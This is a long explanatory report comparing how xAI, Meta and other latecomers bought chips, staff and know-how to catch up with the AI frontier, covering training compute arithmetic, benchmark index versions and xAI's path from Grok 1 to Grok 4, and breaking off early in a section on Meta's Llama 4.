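# Buying a place at the AI frontier: xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared

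## What goes into a frontier model, and how a developer's position is measured

The AI frontier is the level of the most capable models that the public can use at a given date. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have set it for most of the time since 2022. xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all with very large budgets, set out to match these three companies when the three were already ahead. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and has been part of his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026, while Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. A latecomer is a developer that tries to catch up with the leaders, whether it started behind them or fell out of the leading group.

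xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies with the most money to spend on reaching the frontier, and they spent it on different mixtures of chips, experienced staff, data and whole companies. The decisive results came between February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, and December 2026, when Amazon released Ergo, and they varied widely. Explaining why requires knowing what each purchase contributes to a model and how a developer's position is measured.

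### Training, and what it costs in arithmetic

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the predictions slightly better. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

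Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection (anyone can download its parameters), gives an idea of the proportions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens, a middle phase that extended the amount of text the model can take in at once to a million tokens, and then four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. In those weeks the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, and its scores kept rising as Reflection added computing power.

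Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that go into a model. For pretraining, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, explains the 6 in the rule. Running one token through the model takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six. The rule leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the others in a long text, which the handbook adds as a separate term.

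The word "active" matters because many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) accordingly counts only the blocks that a token passes through. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token, so its pretraining took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would overstate the compute by a factor of 21.

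### Utilization

Chips run below their rated speed in training. Utilization (in full, model FLOP utilization) is the useful arithmetic done in a training run divided by the most the chips could in theory have done in the same time.

Nvidia rates the H100, the chip that AI companies bought in bulk from 2023, at 989 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of training-data filtering, uses the same figure in its own compute accounting. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could therefore perform 9.89 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 7.7 × 10²⁶ over 90 days (7.78 million seconds). At 40% utilization, 3.1 × 10²⁶ of those operations would go to training, and the cluster would complete Beam's entire pretraining in about a day. At the 11% utilization reported for xAI, the same cluster would yield 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, the same as 27,500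 chips at 40%.

The handbook treats 40% as a target and anything under 30% as a reason to look for faults. Larger clusters have more trouble reaching the target because splitting a model across more chips leaves more of them waiting for data. *Deep Ignorance* measured 56% on 128 H100s, while the handbook gives 46% for Google's PaLM on 6,144 of Google's own chips. On a cluster of 512 chips, scattering a job across poorly connected machines can make it two to three times slower. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, assumed 15 to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese developers, whose chips exchange data more slowly than the H100, and less than that for reinforcement learning.

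Published utilization figures depend on the denominator. The 56% in *Deep Ignorance* becomes 70% if the denominator is the highest speed that testers have reached on an H100 in practice. In every case, a company can buy the chips, but its own engineers have to achieve the utilization.

### Compute owned, compute used, compute in the final run

A company's chip purchases can be a poor guide to how much computing power its model builders have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) distinguishes the owners of AI chips from their users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, so two of the four latecomers supply computing power to the leaders. Meta owns a very large number of chips, but its frontier laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, gets only some of them. The estimates for December 2025,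 in units of one H100's capacity, cover five developers. SpaceXAI is the name xAI has taken within SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute in use (median estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

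The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their fleets. The gap between who owns capacity and who uses it has since widened, as SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Developers use much of their compute to serve customers. At OpenAI in 2025, this took about half, and research and development (R&D) took the other half. Most R&D compute does not go into the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their totals when they went public. The rest went to smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs would make up a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending,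 because experiments leave chips idle more often. The OpenAI figure is the least certain of the three, because Epoch AI built it from press reports of total spending and its own estimates of what each released model cost.

This division affects the cost of catching up. If a leader spends nine-tenths of its R&D compute budget on finding out what works, a latecomer that can learn the answers from publications, rumor or the leader's own products might avoid much of that spending. One shortcut is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models for this purpose. MiniMax's higher ratio is consistent with a cheaper catch-up, since a developer that experiments less should spend relatively more on final runs. Z.ai's ratio is not, and MiniMax's own falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video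 models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which is fair given that it covers only three companies.

A larger final training run does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI has pointed out that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model.

### Know-how, and what a new hire can carry

Someone can learn that a method works and still be unable to use it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was the cyclist, who keeps her balance without being able to state the rule she follows, and reading that rule would not teach anyone else to ride.

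In a 1974 paper, the sociologist Harry Collins looked for this kind of knowledge in physics by following laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric-pressure) laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. The design had been published, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. Contact with a go-between who knew the literature but had never built the laser did not help, and contact with a builder did not guarantee success. Physicists could tell whether they had picked up the skill only by testing whether their laser fired.

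The study covers only a handful of laboratories copying a bench-top device, so it is limited evidence about AI developers, who also leave much more of their work in writing because so much of it is code. It is still useful for distinguishing between know-how that can be learned from documents and know-how that can be learned only from people who already have it.

Codified know-how, whether published or secret, is whatever people can write down and copy, such as software, the mix of data in a training set, and the settings for a run. The Beam report, a public example, runs to more than 150 pages, with chapters on cleaning data and recovering from hardware failures, and an appendix on tuning. A latecomer can use published methods without hiring anyone. A new hire can also bring codified know-how in her head, although contracts and trade-secret law limit what she may use.

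Personal skill is tacit. An experienced researcher may sense which results from small experiments will hold up at a hundred times the scale, or whether a training run will recover on its own after its error suddenly jumps. This skill moves with the researcher, as it did among the laser builders, and it is much of what a company buys with a very large pay offer.

A team's routines are tacit too, but each member knows only part of them. They include how one group hands data to another, how engineers on night duty restart failed jobs, who can stop a run, and how researchers with rival ideas take turns on the chips. A company that hires one person therefore gets only the part that person knows. A group that moves together brings more, but still has to adapt its routines to different software, different chips and new colleagues with their own habits. When enough of a team leaves, the company may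 be unable to do what it did the year before, even though it still has every document.

### Scores and their versions

The most frequently updated public measure of a developer's position is the Intelligence Index, a composite score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index, in use since November 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one test, models make 132 code changes to open-source software; in another, they work through business projects that last several simulated weeks.

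Tests like these become less useful over time, because the best models eventually score so high that the results no longer distinguish them, and because developers may prepare for questions they have seen. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) therefore dropped a science test that models had mastered and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. Such changes keep the index useful for comparing models at a given time, but scores from different versions cannot be compared.

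xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 53 in April 2026. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the newer Grok 4.6 a score of 61 and put it 23 points above Grok 4.3, which leaves the older model at about 38. Grok 4.3 had not become worse. In June the index had moved to version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) presented as a shift toward agentic work, meaning longer tasks that a model carries out step by step with software tools. Other models show similar breaks.

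| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 53 (version 4.0, April 2026) | about 38 (version 4.1.1, August) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 (version 4.0, June 9) | 60 (version 4.1, June 16) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 (version 4.1.1, September 1) | 50 (version 4.3, later in September) |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 (version 4.1.1, August) | 31 (version 5.0.1) |

Settings don't explain why Grok 4.6's score fell by half, because the current score on Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* page was measured at a higher reasoning effort than the 61. Some new versions of the scale barely change scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a patch in August moved most models by less than a point. Other versions change scores much more, as in January 2026, when top scores went from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat.

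No conversion factor can make scores from different versions of the index comparable. Grok 4.3 lost about 15 points between April and August, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored at 64.9 on its release in June, lost about 3. The gap between them doubled from 12 points to 24, although neither model had changed. The gap between two models therefore depends on the index version almost as much as their scores do.

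The models' order is more stable than their scores. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66, Claude Opus 5 at 63, Claude Fable 5 at 62 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. Later that month, under version 4.3, the same four models scored 53, 51, 50 and 47.

### A fixed scale, and a popular vote

The Epoch Capabilities Index attacks the problem of changing tests directly. It draws on 41 benchmarks and places models and benchmarks on one scale, by a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapted from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

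expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply it separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on a benchmark called WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but has a steeper slope. The software fits C, D and α to all known results at once, and Epoch AI then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

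Old models stay on this scale when harder benchmarks are added, so it can track a developer over several years. But a single number hides differences between skills such as coding and mathematics. The index includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models that few people have tested. Each estimate also has a 90% interval, so a lead of a point or two may be noise. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the underlying paper and contributed researchers to it, though the index belongs to Epoch AI.

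Human-preference rankings measure which answers people like. On the website Arena, users compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. A statistical model similar to the one behind chess ratings turns the votes into scores, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495 and Meta's 1,335, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If the points work as they do in chess, users would prefer Anthropic's answer to xAI's about 51% of the time and to Meta's about 72%.

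xAI was nearly level with the leader on this measure a few months before Grok 4.3 scored more than 20 points below Claude Fable 5 on the harder tests of version 4.1. Part of the difference is due to Anthropic releasing a stronger model in between. Arena's reliance on users' votes probably accounts for some of it too. When Arena corrected an earlier ranking for the length and formatting of answers, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models. Stanford HAI also cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers can raise their rank by testing variants privately. Meta was criticized for doing this with Llama 4. A high rank on Arena is good evidence that users like a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the model can do difficult work.

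Rank and lag are therefore the measures to follow for these four companies, with a date and a version attached to any raw score. Rank is a developer's place in the order on a given day. It can mislead when the field is crowded. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) recorded that six developers had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index in July 2026, up from two in early June, so a company could improve its model and still drop several places. Lag is the number of months a developer takes to match a level of performance after the leaders reach it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and xAI's Grok 4.6, released on August 12, came within a point of it on the same version of the index. xAI's lag at about that level was therefore two months, or a little more if matching requires an equal score.

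### What a natural experiment would require

Ideally, a researcher would test whether compute, hired staff or accumulated know-how decides a developer's position by giving extra chips to some of several identical companies and veteran researchers to others. Since that is impossible, researchers can instead use a natural experiment, a comparison in which events rather than a researcher give different treatments to otherwise similar cases. The best-known example comes from London in the 1850s, where two companies piped water to houses on the same streets, but only one had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. The physician John Snow compared cholera deaths among their customers and found far more among customers of the company that had not moved its intake.

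A clean counterpart in AI would start with two developers that had similar chips, similar data and the same lag. One would then lose or gain a large group of experienced people while its compute stayed the same. Both developers would have to be measured on the same tests before and after the change, with enough months in between for a new model to get from first experiments to release. Isolating the effect of compute would take the reverse case, in which one developer's shipment of chips failed to arrive while its staff stayed the same.

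The reason for the change should be unrelated to how well the company's models were doing, as a court ruling on employment contracts would be. A company that hires because its last model failed might have done better with the next one anyway, and a company whose researchers leave because they see a model failing was already in decline. Routines are the hardest to isolate because outsiders cannot observe them and they change whenever the staff changes. The histories of xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon only partly meet these conditions.

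## xAI from its founding to Grok 4, 2023 to July 2025

xAI's early history comes close to the case in which a developer's computing power changes while its leading researchers stay. Between Grok 2 in August 2024 and Grok 3 in February 2025, the company went from training on about 8,000 chips to training on about 100,000, with most of its founders still in place. In July 2025 its next model, Grok 4, took first place on the Intelligence Index. xAI was then two years old, and many observers concluded that a newcomer with enough chips could buy its way to the frontier.

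### The founding team

*xAI* (Zou, 2026), a profile for investors, traces the company to Musk's break with OpenAI, which he had helped found in 2015. He left its board in 2018 after the other leaders rejected his proposal to fold it into his car company, Tesla. When he announced xAI in July 2023, he had recruited 11 people. Gizmodo reported that all of them had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research or Tesla. Their past projects included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II.

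xAI started with people who had recently worked for the developers it wanted to catch. Igor Babuschkin, who led much of the early research, came from DeepMind and OpenAI. According to Fortune (2023), Toby Pohlen had spent more than six years at DeepMind, Greg Yang had spent five years at Microsoft Research, Kyle Kosic came from OpenAI's technical staff, and Ross Nordeen had managed technical programs at Tesla for nearly four years.

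The founders had also invented some of the field's standard tools. Their opening statement, quoted by Silicon Republic, listed the Adam optimizer, batch normalization and layer normalization among their contributions. Adam sets how far each parameter moves after a batch of training text, and the two normalization methods keep the numbers inside a model from growing or shrinking out of control. Jimmy Ba co-wrote the papers that introduced Adam and layer normalization, and Christian Szegedy co-wrote the batch normalization paper.

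Another item on the list, μTransfer, saves computing power directly. Before a training run, a developer must choose settings such as the learning rate, which governs how strongly each batch changes the parameters. The best settings normally shift as a model grows, but Yang and his co-authors found a way to scale a model's internals so that they stay nearly the same at every size. In 2022 they tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train one of 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much computing power as pretraining the larger model.

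The methods in these papers allowed xAI to begin near the state of the art in 2023, but gave it no lead over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which could read the papers too. The founders could add skill in using the methods and a sense of which ideas had failed at their previous employers.

### Grok 1 and Grok 2

xAI built Grok 1 in four months and released it in November 2023 to paying users of X, the social network that Musk had bought as Twitter. The company had no large cluster of its own. It trained its early models on X's servers and later on rented machines in Oracle's cloud, according to Capacity Media's *Musk to double xAI’s Colossus cluster to 200K GPUs for Grok 3*.

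xAI's models improved quickly, though from a low base. Grok 1.5, which followed in March 2024, scored 50.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 23.9% for Grok 1. Zou reports that it scored 81.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with about 86% for GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year earlier, so xAI was more than 12 months behind at that level.

Grok 2 came out in August 2024. R&D World reports that xAI trained it on just 8,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the kind of chip used for training). xAI did not use Colossus, the cluster that made the company famous. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is consistent with the GPU count, since 8,000 H100s at 40% utilization would perform that many operations in about 110 days. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released the month before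 Grok 2, at 3.8 × 10²⁵. In xAI's own tests, Grok 2 beat versions of GPT-4 and Claude on some benchmarks. Thirteen months after its founding, xAI had trained a model with about as much compute as GPT-4 and got comparable results.

### Building Colossus in 122 days

Musk wanted a cluster of 100,000 chips and was quoted 18 to 24 months. He said such a wait "means losing is a certainty", according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*. xAI decided to manage the project itself, and its *Our gigafactory of compute* gives the construction time as 122 days.

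xAI avoided much of the usual work by using an existing building, an empty Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, that was large enough and in good condition. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, compares the 122 days with about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on an undeveloped site. Such comparisons favor xAI a little, because it began with walls, a roof and an industrial power connection.

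But the factory came with a 15-megawatt power connection, far too small for 100,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for the other hardware around each chip and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, which gives 1.7 kilowatts per chip, or 170 megawatts for all 100,000 at full load. By the same calculation, 15 megawatts could power fewer than 9,000.

xAI generated the missing electricity on the site. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, consider this the most impressive part of the project. xAI rented 16-megawatt gas turbines that ordinary trucks can carry, along with 34 truck-mounted gas engine systems. Renting mattered because the factories that make such turbines had long waiting lists, and a new connection to the grid can take years. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) found, the Memphis utility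 was still working on the substation for xAI's first 150 megawatts, and the company was running temporary generators. Other developers have since copied the approach.

Local residents bore some of the burden. In a letter to Musk, Democratic congressman Frank Pallone wrote that xAI had installed at least 16 turbines by June 12, 2024, without any air permits. He put their capacity at 105 megawatts and their potential nitrogen oxide emissions at hundreds of tons a year (Pallone, 2026). Such permits can take a year or more even in states that issue them quickly, according to Pandey and colleagues. A company that waited for one could hardly have matched xAI's 122 days.

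xAI improvised on cooling too, leasing a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, according to R&D World. The company also installed Tesla Megapack batteries to even out the load, because a training cluster's power demand swings sharply as thousands of chips start and stop together.

The chips also had to exchange data quickly, because they combine their results after each batch and one congested link can delay them all. xAI connected them with Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version of Ethernet, which steers traffic around congestion. NVIDIA (2024) reported data throughput of 95%, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet at this scale, and said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Both figures come from the seller. The 95% figure also covers only the network, and chips can sit idle for many other reasons, so it does not imply high utilization.

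Engineers then had to find the faults, which R&D World says included mismatched firmware, bad cables and occasional errors in individual transistors. xAI doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days, a stage it dates to February 2025. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm, still ranked Colossus as the largest fully operational cluster at a single site. xAI's parent company leased all of Colossus to Anthropic in May 2026, as ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Signs SpaceX Colossus 1 Data Center to Boost Capacity* (2026) describes.

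Several of xAI's rivals could have paid for a cluster of this size, but none had one running as early. xAI was faster partly because of its construction know-how. It seems to have kept that advantage, since SpaceX reports that the first cluster at xAI's second site took only 91 days.

### Grok 3, February 2025

At the launch of Grok 3, xAI's researchers said the model used 10 to 15 times as much training compute as Grok 2, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 15 times its figure for Grok 2. No earlier model in Epoch AI's data had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

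The estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations is only partly independent, because it relies on statements by xAI and Musk about the hardware and the length of training. It is also near the upper end of what the cluster could have performed. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need about 135 days to reach it, and Colossus came online only in September 2024. A 90-day run would have given 3.1 × 10²⁶, a third less. Either figure is at least about ten times Grok 2's.

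xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) compares the model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, with four competitors. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and SimpleQA asks for short facts.

| Test | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 75.4% | 64.7% | 59.1% | 53.6% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.9% | 79.1% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 78.0% |
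| SimpleQA | 43.6% | 44.3% | 24.9% | 38.2% | 28.4% |

Grok 3 led clearly in science and narrowly on MMLU-Pro, and came just behind Gemini on facts. Users also liked it, and an early version that xAI had entered as "chocolate" topped the Arena ranking, where Grok 3 scored 1,402.

The reasoning version caused an argument. xAI's most striking result was 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition held a week before the launch. The model answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer, a method called cons@64. This can raise a score a great deal, because a model that solves a problem on only 40% of its attempts will usually submit the right answer if its wrong answers are scattered.

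xAI's chart showed the gain from voting as an extra segment on top of Grok 3's bars. Beside them stood OpenAI's o3-mini-high with its single-attempt score and no extra segment. Employees of OpenAI objected publicly that this made Grok 3 look better than a model that had beaten it, since on single attempts both of xAI's reasoning models scored below o3-mini-high. Babuschkin answered that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared OpenAI's models with one another. xAI had disclosed its method in the announcement, so the fault lay in the comparison. With equal numbers of attempts, Grok 3 belonged among the leading reasoning models but had no clear lead over them.

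### Grok 4 and the move into reinforcement learning

Five months later xAI did take the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where it had never been first before. Grok 4, released on July 9, 2025, scored 73 on the version of the index then in use. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 70, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus had 64.

Grok 4 used about as much pretraining compute as Grok 3. xAI put the additional chip time into reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the model's answer, for example by comparing a number or running code. While training the reasoning version of Grok 3, xAI had noticed that results kept improving as it added compute. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes the next step as reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on the 200,000-chip cluster. The company also collected checkable problems from many fields beyond mathematics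 and programming.

How much total training grew depends on what is counted. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* notes that xAI disclosed using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Musk told viewers of the launch that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", according to R&D World. He multiplied the tenfold increase between Grok 2 and Grok 3 by another tenfold increase for Grok 4, but the second increase applied to reinforcement learning, which had been a small part of Grok 3's training.

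If pretraining took the same chip time for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and reinforcement learning added a tenth as much for Grok 3 and about as much again for Grok 4, total chip time rose by about 80%. The number of operations rose by less, because a model in reinforcement learning writes out its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching data from memory. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 17 times its estimate for Grok 2.

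| Model | Release | Main hardware | Epoch AI's compute estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | X's servers, rented cloud | not on the list of models above 10²⁵ |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | about 8,000 GPUs | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Colossus, first 100,000 GPUs | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Colossus, 200,000 GPUs | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

The last row is the least certain. Epoch AI calculates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that it relied on statements from xAI that are often vague. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that many hours, the chips would have to average 57% of the H100's usual rated speed. That seems too high for a run with so much reinforcement learning, unless xAI used a less precise number format, which would let the chips work faster.

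### How Grok 4 did outside the benchmarks

xAI's announcement had many records to report. Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where the previous best among closed models was about 8%. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel and combines their work, reached 50.7% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Grok 4 itself got 25.4% on the exam, by Zou's account, so part of the Heavy version's result came from spending far more compute on each question.

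Nearly all of these tests have short, self-contained questions with answers that a program can check, and xAI had trained the model on problems of this type. In everyday work, by contrast, a programmer who asks for a change to an existing product needs a model that can navigate thousands of files, follow loosely worded instructions and leave everything else working. The benchmark list in xAI's announcement included competition programming but no test of repairing existing software, a task for which Anthropic was promoting its models at the time. In August xAI released a separate model for such work, grok-code-fast-1, which suggests that the company saw Grok 4 as a poor fit, though speed and price were also reasons to want a smaller model.

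One contrary result comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business over a long period. Grok 4 finished with an average of $4,694 across only five runs, compared with $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for human participants. xAI itself described the model's training as limited to "verifiable rewards in controlled domains" and named complex real-world problems as the next goal.

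Despite Grok 4's three-point lead on the index, businesses choosing a model in July 2025 had reasons to hesitate. The day before the launch, the Grok chatbot on X, which still ran on an earlier model, posted a series of antisemitic replies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported them alongside the resignation of X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino. After the launch, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested political subjects. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* pointed out that xAI had published no model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests and known weaknesses.

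### Was compute enough?

xAI drew a simple lesson from its rise. "Progress in AI is driven by compute," xAI wrote of Colossus, and SpaceX later told investors that leadership in AI would depend on the ability to add computing capacity quickly. Outside observers often put it more cautiously. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a newsletter article from early 2025, took the model as a sign that more training compute "remains a viable path" to better models. That is a much weaker claim than saying compute suffices, and the evidence for it is good. Between Grok 2 and Grok 3 the company multiplied its training compute by ten or more within six months, kept most of its senior researchers, and moved from the level of GPT-4 into the leading group.

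Other things changed in those six months, though. OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a working method for training one in January 2025. xAI could learn from both that reinforcement learning would work. It was also hiring, and its engineers were gaining experience with each training run.

Comparing Grok 3 with DeepSeek-V3 also helps show how much xAI's extra compute improved its model. DeepSeek-V3, released two months before Grok 3, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 3 used about 140 times as much compute and scored 16 points higher on GPQA and 4 points higher on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek, a capable team, was not far behind with far less compute, though the extra points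 may be worth a great deal because gains become harder near the top of a test.

Comparisons with the American leaders are harder. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it inferred the figures for some other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from benchmark scores, so using those figures to show that compute determines scores would be circular. Ba said at the launch that Grok 4 had ten times the reinforcement learning compute of any rival model. If he was right, that advantage gained it three points over o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that OpenAI and Google got more out of each operation.

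OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4 and trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which is evidence against the idea that the largest final training run produces the best model. It is weaker evidence against the importance of compute in general, because Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch also projected that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

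Engineering also accounted for much of the progress that outsiders credited to Colossus. xAI reports that new infrastructure and algorithms made Grok 4's training six times as compute-efficient. Without that improvement, the same reinforcement learning run would have needed the equivalent of 1.2 million chips for the same period. The sixfold figure is xAI's own, and the company does not name the baseline, but even a twofold gain would have been equivalent to doubling the size of Colossus.

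Outsiders can't measure how much of this came from the founders' experience. The early models are the best evidence that it mattered, since xAI produced Grok 1 in four months and matched GPT-4 within 13 months, on hardware that many companies could have rented. Experience also reduces the number of experiments a developer has to run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers need these experiments before they commit to a long and expensive training run. People who had already seen the results of similar experiments at OpenAI or DeepMind could spare xAI some of them.

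According to Social Media Today, Meta had about 600,000 GPUs when Grok 4 came out, three times as many as xAI's Colossus, yet its Llama 4 models had disappointed that spring. Having the most chips therefore doesn't guarantee the best model. The amount of compute used to train a model may still matter, because Meta had not put all those chips into one large run. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for the largest Llama 4 model, which was still in training at the time, is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a ninth of Grok 3's.

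## Meta's Llama 4, April 2025

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it had far more chips than xAI and had already trained three generations of Llama, its family of open-weight language models, but it still fell behind. The two models it released trailed DeepSeek-V3, which came from a much smaller company, and Meta never released the third and largest. This is evidence that neither chips nor experience is enough to keep a developer near the frontier only if Meta used the chips it owned and still had the experience.

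### Llama 3.1 in 2024

The previous generation had done well. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) rates the 405-billion-parameter version, the largest, as the best open-weight model at the time. It also came close to the closed models. In Meta's tests it scored 73.4% on MMLU-Pro and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Those scores are roughly level with the ones xAI later published for GPT-4o in its Grok 3 comparison, and below those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Meta and xAI may have run the tests differently.

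Meta's lead among open-weight developers lasted about five months, until DeepSeek released V3 in December. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) call this loss "the real wake-up call" for the company.

### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. They were Meta's first mixture-of-experts models. According to the launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), each token in every second layer of Maverick passes through one shared block of parameters and one of 128 specialized blocks, the experts. Maverick therefore uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and needs about a twenty-fourth of the arithmetic that Llama 3.1 405B does.

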